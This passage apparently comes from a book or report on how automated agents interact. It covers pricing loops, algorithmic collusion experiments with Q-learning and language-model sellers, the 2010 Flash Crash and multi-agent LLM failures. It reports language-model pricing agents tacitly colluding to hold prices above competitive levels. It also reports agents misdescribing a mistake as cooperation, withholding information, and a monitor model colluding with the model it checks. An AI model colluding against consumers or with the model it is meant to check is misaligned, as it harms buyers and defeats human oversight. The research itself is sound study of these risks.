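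The panel also found that voltage regulation practices differed. Better equipment at any one power station would not have solved this problem. European grid operators already had binding technical rules in 2025. Such rules can require each company to meet its own obligations, but somebody still has to check that the companies' actions work together when several things go wrong within a minute and a half.

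## Programs that set prices against each other

Pricing programs can affect one another just by reading each other's prices on a web page, without the wires that connect power stations. In April 2011 two such programs raised the price of a biology book to nearly $23.7 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, watched the price climb for days and described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

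### Two rules and one book

Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992, was out of print. A researcher in Eisen's laboratory looked for it on Amazon and found 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, both had thousands of customer ratings. Their prices rose every day, and Eisen worked out that each seller's program was basing its price on the other's. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

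Each rule made commercial sense. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He suspected that bordeebook didn't have one, but it could rely on its better ratings to attract a customer, then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that bordeebook starts at $35. Profnath's program then sets its price at $34.94, and bordeebook's program raises its own to $44.40. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after n rounds bordeebook's price is 35 × 1.268^n dollars. It passes $1,000 after 15 rounds, $1 million after 44 and $23.7 million after 57. Eisen's figures fit this growth rate. He saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring that to the peak of $23.7 million.

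More generally, if one program charges a times its rival's price and the rival charges b times the first one's price, each round multiplies both prices by ab. The prices grow without limit if ab is greater than 1, shrink towards zero if it is less than 1, and stay the same if it equals 1. Either rule is harmless against a fixed price. If the rival's copy stays at $35, profnath's program would charge $34.94, or bordeebook's would charge $44.47, and that price would not change again. A seller who tested either program against a list of fixed prices would have found no fault.

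The price peaked on 18 April. The next day, presumably because somebody had noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the loop much earlier. The loop was easy to observe because the prices were public and a biologist could deduce both rules without seeing any code. It also took weeks, whereas programs that trade shares can react to each other in a fraction of a second.

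### Price wars among IBM's pricebots

If both sellers had used profnath's rule, ab would have been about 0.997, and the price would have halved every 204 rounds. Researchers at IBM had simulated price wars like this more than ten years earlier. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Kephart, later helped work out the company's plan for self-managing computers.

"Shopbots" were programs that compared prices for buyers. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, asked what would happen if sellers responded with "pricebots", which adjust prices automatically. In their slides for a talk, *Shopbot Economics* (1999), they reported repeated price wars when each pricebot chose whatever price would earn most at that moment and some buyers, but not all, looked at only one seller.

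In a simple example, two sellers use programs to price an item that costs them 50 cents, and each of 100 buyers will pay up to $1. Half the buyers choose a seller at random, and the other half buy from the cheaper one. The cheaper seller therefore gets 75 customers and the more expensive one gets 25. The programs undercut each other a cent at a time until one charges 67 cents. If the other drops to 66 cents, its seller earns 75 × $0.16, or $12.00. If it gives up the buyers who compare prices and charges $1, its seller earns 25 × $0.50, or $12.50. It therefore raises its price to $1, its rival follows to 99 cents, and the undercutting begins again.

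Better information did not reliably prevent price wars. *Price dynamics and quality in information markets* compared five pricing strategies, ranging from one with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power to ones that needed very little of either. Prices settled under all five when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most of the strategies led to large, repeated price wars when buyers cared mainly about price.

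In *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) also studied whether machine learning could raise pricebots' profits. A program that took the future into account might learn not to start a price war. That would make prices steadier, but buyers might pay more.

### Learning to punish a price cut

Brown and Duguid included "engineer a cartel" in their half-joking list of things machines would have to manage among themselves. Twenty years later, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that fairly simple programs could learn to do something very similar. Automatic pricing was common by then. The paper cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

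Their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can remember, such as the prices both sellers charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After each round the program updates one entry:

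new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. For example, if α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, an old estimate of 10, a profit of 2 and a best next estimate of 10 give a new estimate of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 10), or 10.15. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

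Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The programs could not communicate, knew nothing about the market and had no instruction to cooperate. They consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though usually somewhat less than a monopolist would. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but it was still substantial with three or four.

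High prices alone do not prove collusion. Economists reserve the word for a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of past rounds raised prices even more than programs that could remember. Programs without memory couldn't punish a price cut, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that they had failed to learn the best strategy. In Calvano and colleagues' own simulation, when one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

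*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a four-seller version of this market that show why punishment works. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each seller earns 0.20 a round. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. If all four then drop to the competitive price of 1.33, each earns 0.08. The seller that cut its price first gained 0.14 in one round but then loses 0.12 a round, so two rounds of punishment cost it more than it gained.

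### Margins at German petrol stations

Outside a simulation, researchers rarely know which sellers use pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer this for petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. German stations must publish their prices, so the researchers could track four measures of each station's behaviour, including how often it changed its price each day and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

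Stations that adopt the software may differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of only the adoption explained by encouragement from a brand's headquarters, using the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for that encouragement.

Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, summarize its results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), an article for a competition-law journal. They report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. A margin is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel, so a station making 8 cents a litre would make about 9 with the first increase and 11 with the second.

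The most important finding for oversight, quoted in Harrington (2024), is that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted the software. An inspector who studied a town where only one of two stations had the software would have found no effect on margins, although the same software might raise them once the other station installed it.

Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles punishment for undercutting, although a station might also match a cut just to keep its customers. The study gives good evidence that the software raised margins, but weaker evidence that it did so through collusion. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

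### Language models as pricing managers

Calvano and colleagues' programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, but a firm would still have to let a program experiment on real customers for a long time, while competitors could exploit its mistakes. Many economists therefore doubted that such collusion would occur in practice.

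*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) tested language models, which come already trained, in the same kind of market. Two agents running on GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received the prices and its own results from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a program.

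The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level of 1.47, and how far above depended on a few words in the instructions. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69. A second version, which repeated that profit came first, led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers ran this second version again with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, still above the competitive level but below the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were only a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

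To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 0.04 more than it had originally. A sentence about undercutting lowered its price by about the same amount. So the notes influenced the price, but only slightly, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. Another obvious remedy was to tell the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make punishment less of a threat, but this hardly changed the average price.

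### When the sellers use different models

Competing shops may well buy software built on different models. Lee tested combinations of the cheapest current models from four companies in markets with four sellers, using instructions adapted from those of Fish and colleagues. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows a selection of the results, where 0 per cent means that the sellers earned the competitive profit and 100 per cent means that they earned as much as a monopolist.

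| Models running the four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
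| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

These results confirm that language models can keep prices high without communicating, even with four sellers, but not every model does so. In most runs, the GPT sellers lost customers because their prices drifted too far above the monopoly level, which left both buyers and sellers worse off.

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers either. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average, and two Gemini sellers were enough to keep prices high in a market with two DeepSeek sellers. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less profitable for sellers than the average single-model market. With 20 runs per combination, the other differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Lee also used one set of instructions and small models, and larger models may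 behave differently.

Some of this may not have been collusion in the economists' sense. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, but it was a mistake. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about a fifth of the time. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because the programs had stopped reacting, rather than because the threat of punishment deterred undercutting. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment also reacted weakly. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round.

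### How far the simulations can be trusted

The objection about training time largely doesn't apply to language models, since Lee's Claude sellers settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds. The objection that the markets are too simple is harder to dismiss, because real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and customers who remember being overcharged. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and differences in quality, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out much of the real world.

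Researchers also disagree about what makes learning programs appear to collude. Lee's review cites studies in which the apparent collusion came from too little experimentation, and others in which it depended on how the programs learned. For example, a program that also calculates what it would have earned at other prices may end up pricing competitively. Firms might avoid the problem by choosing a different design, but they have little reason to look for one that lowers their profits.

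The German study measured what real stations earned, so it avoids the problem of an artificial market. But it couldn't examine the software, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing programs work. Margins did rise, and the simulations show how collusion could arise, but nobody has shown that such collusion explains the higher margins.

### Why one program reveals no agreement

People who form a cartel usually have to talk, and investigators can look for a record of those conversations. Two pricing programs can reach the same result without exchanging any messages except their prices.

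An inspector who opened one of the Q-learning programs would find a table of numbers. The table might show that a low price is the best response to a rival's low price, but this is also true in ordinary competition. With a language model, the inspector could read the instructions, but they would only set the goal of maximizing profit, which almost any firm shares. Asking the model would not help either. In October 2024 Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. Merchants given that answer could all act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

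In Lee's experiment, the agents' notes included words such as "collude" or "collusion" in between a fifth and a third of all rounds for three of the four models. But Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. Telling agents not to collude may not prevent it, either. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

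Clark and Ershov see one advantage in software, because a program's rules are in its code, while a human manager's pricing strategy is hidden in the manager's head. Authorities could test a program in simulated markets before a firm used it, and flag it if it punished price cuts in order to keep prices high. This is a good idea for programs with fixed rules, but it is less reliable for programs whose behaviour depends on their competitors. When DeepSeek sellers competed only with each other, they captured 24 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, but they captured 87 per cent when they shared a market with Gemini. A regulator who tested DeepSeek only against copies of itself would have badly underestimated the risk. With ten models to choose from, a market of four sellers has 715 possible combinations, not counting differences in their instructions.

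The programs that harm consumers need not belong to competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of language-model agents that shop on consumers' behalf. The consumers lose money, but an investigator looking for a cartel of rival sellers would not find one.

### What the law requires as proof

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, not high prices themselves. Clark and Ershov explained in 2023 that authorities had therefore concentrated on evidence of explicit communication and avoided relying on prices alone, since it is hard to be certain that collusion caused them. All the petrol stations in a town may, for example, raise prices on the same day because crude oil has become more expensive. In most jurisdictions, a firm that independently installs pricing software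 would not break the law, even if its competitors do the same and prices rise. Lee describes the law in 2026 as still generally requiring an agreement.

Existing law does cover people who agree to fix prices and use software to do it. It may also cover firms that coordinate through a shared supplier, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. By 2023 plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, claiming that it let landlords coordinate on higher prices. It is therefore important to know whether firms use the same program. In Germany, Harrington notes, many fuel stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but the researchers could not see which program each station used. Clark and Ershov want authorities to carry out a census of pricing software.

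Some economists want the law to prohibit pricing rules that support collusion, even if no one has communicated. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms caught in prohibited conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of holding software suppliers liable.

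Any such rule would have to specify which firm to blame. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market in Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers kept the price up, but DeepSeek sellers charged six cents less and earned more. Lee points out that the firm that gained most had only followed, so a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find the one that gained least.

Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He expects companies to understand how their pricing technology works. A petrol station's owner could understand the station's software and still not know whether it would raise prices, because that also depends on what the station across the road has installed.

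## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, programs trading American futures and shares drove prices down and back up in little more than half an hour, whereas the two programs that overpriced a biology book took weeks. At one point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down almost 1,000 points, though no news could explain the fall.

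The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), their staffs wrote that the crash began with one large automated sale. Other researchers accept most of their timeline but disagree about how much of the crash that sale explains.

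### A sale paced by volume

The sale consisted of "E-minis", which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day. An investment company that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on them if share prices fall.

At 2:32 pm New York time, when prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, one such company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program tried to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The regulators did not name the company, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed, a fund manager from Kansas.

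Pacing a sale by volume is reasonable because a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one. But the company had made a similar sale more carefully before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also accounted for price and time. According to the CFTC and SEC, the first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast.

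### How resales led to more sales

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold large positions. Their resales created a feedback loop with the selling program.

1. The selling program sells contracts, and high-frequency traders buy many of them.
2. These traders soon hold as much as they are willing to, so they sell contracts on, often to each other.
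3. Every resale adds to the trading volume, although the contracts still have no long-term owner.
4. The selling program measures the higher volume and sells faster.
5. Sellers have to accept lower prices, other buyers withdraw, and the next round begins with more contracts and fewer people to take them.

The CFTC and SEC found the clearest sign of this between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 pm, when high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A program set to sell at 9 per cent of trading volume would respond to those trades by selling about 2,400 more contracts, 12 times the traders' net purchases.

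A simplified model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the following minute, counting the first sale. If the volume in one minute is V, then in the next it is

10,000 + 0.09 × k × V

If k is 1, the volume settles just below 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If k is 10, the volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. If k is 12 or more, 0.09 × k is greater than 1, so the volume never settles and keeps growing, as the book's price did. Real traders wouldn't resell at a constant rate, but k depends on their behavior, so an engineer could not find its value by studying the selling program.

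By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

### What each program's log would show

An auditor who looked at any one program would have had trouble finding a fault. The table lists the rules that four kinds of program or order followed and what their records would probably show.

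| Program or order | Rule | What its own log would show | What the log would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program | Sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume | Sales close to the target every minute | How much of that volume was resale |
| High-frequency trader | Resell quickly and hold little | Thousands of trades and a small holding | That many buyers were doing the same |
| Arbitrage program | Buy futures and sell shares when futures are cheaper | Matching purchases and sales | That these sales carried the fall to the stock market |
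| Stop-loss order | Sell if the price falls to a set level | One sale, triggered as instructed | That many other orders had the same trigger |

The exchange doesn't tell traders who they are trading with, so a high-frequency firm could not have filled in the last column from its own data.

The table is partly inferred, because the records of individual accounts are confidential. But Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, had CFTC data on every account that traded the main E-mini contract on 6 May and the three days before, and grouped the accounts by behaviour. They found that the second-by-second relationship between changes in high-frequency traders' holdings and changes in price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days. These traders and the slower "market makers" together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of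 75,000.

The market makers' usual pattern of buying as prices fell and selling as prices rose did change during the crash. A regulator watching for unusual behaviour might therefore have noticed it among these slower traders, but not among the fast ones who passed contracts around.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. Its computers do this when stop-loss orders threaten to set off a cascade of sales that would move the price beyond a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about half a per cent. During the halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but none were carried out. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does each morning, and normal trading resumed.

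Prices stabilized and soon began to rise. By 3:08 pm the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the crash.

The five-second halt most likely helped by giving buyers time to place orders before anyone could sell at a still lower price. It had little effect on the selling program's measure of volume, since it lasted only a twelfth of the minute over which volume was measured. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell and sold them while prices were recovering, so it is hard to argue that the recovery came from the seller giving up. The timing fits the view that the halt helped, but a single recovery can't prove it, and prices might have turned without the halt.

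The most useful lesson for oversight is that the halt stopped the whole market rather than one trader. To stop only the trader responsible, the exchange would have had to identify it within seconds, and researchers were still arguing about who was responsible years later. Stopping that trader might not have helped anyway, because the high-frequency traders would still have held contracts they wanted to sell. The exchange needed only a measure of danger and a limit, and circuit breakers are attractive for networks of AI agents for the same reason. No person could have understood the situation in five seconds, so the halt relied on a rule that people had chosen beforehand.

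This worked because one exchange handled all E-mini trading. Shares traded on many exchanges, which had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger it. While futures recovered, many shares kept falling because the programs that normally bought them had stopped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 different shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades were for small investors. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body later cancelled the 20,000 trades.

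Cancelling trades let people undo some of the harm, which they can't do after a blackout. But the cutoff for cancellation was arbitrary. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who sold it for $17 did not. Cancellation can also discourage buyers in the next crash, because a trader who buys a share at $15 and quickly resells it at $20 may have the purchase cancelled and still owe the share to the second buyer.

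### Was one seller to blame?

In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed defended itself by saying that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis at the time, that the market normally absorbed sales of this size, and that the price had risen during its trade. The price did rise in the later part of the sale, after the halt, even though the program sold more contracts then than it had before the halt. This doesn't rule out that the program contributed to the fall, but it suggests that the number of contracts was not enough to cause a crash by itself.

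The CFTC and SEC described nervous markets, few buyers and the behaviour of other programs, and did not claim that the size of the trade alone was enough to cause the crash. The trade columnist Rob Daly drew a simpler conclusion from their findings, writing in *The Telltale Trade* that the cause wasn't systemic but "an inopportune trade" that "could have happened to anyone". But if any trader can bring down a market by choosing an unsuitable setting on an ordinary program, that seems a good reason to call the problem systemic.

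High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused it but had contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of others. The published version shows that on normal days such traders get ahead by buying a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at one price, just before the price rises. The paper is not an entirely independent check on the official account, because the CFTC and SEC had drawn on an early version of it.

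Other critics questioned how the sale had worked. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately, but only offered contracts and waited for buyers. Such a seller is less likely to push the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that half of the seller's orders were for immediate trade. They put more weight on a possible breakdown of arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index. If that arbitrage fails, buyers in one market can no longer relieve selling pressure in the other.

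In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home near Heathrow Airport. American authorities accused him of "spoofing", which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. The exchange publishes the waiting orders nearest the current price without traders' names, and many trading programs use them to judge supply and demand. If a spoofer offers thousands of contracts for sale, those programs may lower their prices, and the spoofer can then buy at the lower price and cancel the offer. Such an offer would be a deliberate version of the false data that the National Research Council had warned about in sensor networks.

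Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The CFTC announced in *Release Number 7486-16* (2016) that he had admitted its allegations and that his orders had distorted E-mini prices over several years. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash, or foreseen it as a result of his orders. They supported the 2010 account and blamed market conditions combined with a large sale carried out in a damaging way. Sarao's admission is good evidence that he placed fake orders, but he was in no better position than the regulators to know how those orders had affected everyone else's programs.

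In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced Navinder Sarao to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), prosecutors had asked that he serve no more time in jail because he had helped them identify other cheats. He had clearly broken the law, though his part in the crash is doubtful. In 2010, officials would not say whether the company behind the large sale might be penalized.

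### Months to explain a few minutes

The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. Compliance Week reported that in the 151-page document they had so far found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, and listed six main hypotheses and findings still under investigation. They published the full report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. It contained no recommendations for preventing another one, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An advisory committee supplied those in February 2011.

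Investigators had plenty of records, but these were scattered among exchanges and not precise enough. Kirilenko and colleagues' data gave the time of each trade only to the nearest second, with a number showing its order within that second. At the height of the crash, high-frequency traders were exchanging almost 2,000 contracts a second. Records of completed trades also omit part of the evidence, because programs react to orders that others place and withdraw without trading. According to Fortune (2016), Aldrich and colleagues claimed to be the first to examine that day's trading by the millisecond, more than five years after the crash. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) reported that even they thought it impossible to reconstruct everything that had happened.

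The SEC proposed a single "consolidated audit trail" to track orders across all the stock exchanges. It adopted the proposal in 2012, but brokers began reporting to the system only in 2020.

Regulators began adding safeguards before they could explain the crash. Two weeks after it, the SEC chair, Mary Schapiro, told a Senate hearing that the agency was already working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. They could do this because a circuit breaker can work even when no one knows why prices are falling. But the new pauses applied to each share separately, unlike the halt that had worked in Chicago.

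### 24 August 2015

By 2015, this rule required exchanges to pause a share or fund for five minutes if its price reached a limit above or below its recent average and stayed there for 15 seconds. American shares opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August that year, after worries about the Chinese economy had pushed down markets around the world. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 halts that day. A commissioner cited an estimate, reported by Markets Media, that exchange-traded funds accounted for more than 1,000 of them, about 85 per cent.

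An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and arbitrage normally keeps its price close to the basket's value. If the fund gets too cheap, traders buy it and sell the shares it holds. They can't do this safely when some of those shares aren't trading. Suppose a fund has ten holdings of equal value, and four of them are halted and might reopen up to 10 per cent lower. The fund could then be worth 4 per cent less than the last prices imply, so a cautious trader would buy only at a discount of at least 4 per cent. That discount may be enough to halt the fund too, which leaves anyone who uses its price to value something else without a current price.

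On the morning of 24 August 2015, some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Futures prices were not a reliable guide before the opening either. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini had already fallen 5 per cent, the most its rules allowed before the stock market opened. It also found that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse. Each halt followed its rule, so the safeguards had the same weakness as the programs they were meant to control.

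Writing for the fund manager BlackRock, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called 24 August 2015 the first real test of the post-2010 reforms. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds, so it had an interest in the rules. The paper said that the market worked for most of the day and that the trouble was concentrated in the first hour. That is a fair defence of trading halts in general, but the opening is also when traders most need to find out what things are worth.

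More than two years later, the SEC (2017) published an assessment of how the halts had affected options and futures linked to the halted shares. Its economists had hired the consulting firm Cornerstone Research to do the analysis. They agreed with the firm's findings but called them preliminary and the method suitable for exploratory work.

The rule for halting the entire stock market stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had worked as intended. The price falls that triggered it had an obvious cause and had been building for days, so they are weak evidence of how the rule would perform in a crash that lasts four minutes.

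## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

Nobody can write down the rules a language-model agent follows, as investigators could afterwards for the trading programs of May 2010. Researchers therefore give groups of agents tasks and observe what happens. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues proposed a framework for this research that classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by what people want from the agents.

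Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two agents planning a trip each assume the other has booked the hotel. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two firms' agents might flood a supplier with duplicate orders to keep scarce parts from each other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing agents work together to keep prices high.

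The framework also includes seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table do not come from Hammond and colleagues, and several are from the cases described above.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A buyer's agent can't tell whether a seller's agent is bluffing about its stock |
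| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | Margins in small German markets rose only if every petrol station had pricing software |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits | Shops keep the pricing program that earns most, even if it does so by colluding |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two programs raised the price of a biology book to $23.7 million |
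| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises or tell who is reliable | Two buyers would save by sharing a delivery, but neither agent trusts the other to pay |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts have abilities or goals together that none has alone | One agent collects addresses, another writes letters, and together they run a fraud |
| Multi-agent security | Linking agents gives attackers new openings | One fake order misleads many trading programs |

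Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent safe does not make the group safe. Users' interests can conflict, errors that would be acceptable in one agent can compound when other agents build on them, and a group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has. The problem also affects AI safety research, because some proposals for controlling AI use one model to check another, and the check fails if the two collude.

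Some miscoordination can reasonably be attributed to defects in individual agents, since a properly designed agent would take other agents into account. But a designer can't test an agent against every other agent it will meet, many of which don't exist yet. Still, the argument that a group can fail without a defect in any member shows only that such failures are possible. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues themselves described groups of advanced agents as rare, and often confined to highly controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

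### What experts worried about more

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the larger incidents of 2026.

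The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information as the five most severe risks. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor among the five that experts most often chose when asked which three worried them most. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

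Experts may have counted some of their concern about groups under other categories. One described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk in their own right. Someone who thinks this way would count an attack by a thousand linked agents as a cyberattack. Another expert feared that people would lose track of millions of agents and depend on them too heavily to "just turn it off". This fear is close to the passage that had troubled Bill Joy.

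The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, so just 109 of the 272 rated multi-agent risks. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what specialists fear than of what will happen. Saeri and colleagues also note a disagreement about whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. More data wouldn't settle it, because it depends on how much blame people think a distant cause deserves.

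### Where teams of agents break down

Teams of agents often fail without any attacker or conflict of interest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noticed that teams often did little better than single agents on standard tests, and investigated the causes of failure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of what agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building teams. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families and worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Between 41 and 86.7 per cent of attempts failed, depending on the system.

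The researchers studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. To test the categories, several annotators labelled the same traces separately. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the remaining traces.

Some failures came from how people had designed the team, for example without a clear rule for when to stop. Others arose between agents. In one trace, an agent had information that a login name had to be a phone number but didn't pass it to the agent it was working for, which kept trying the wrong name. The rest came from weak checking. When ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, wrote a chess program, its reviewer checked that the code compiled but not that the pieces moved legally.

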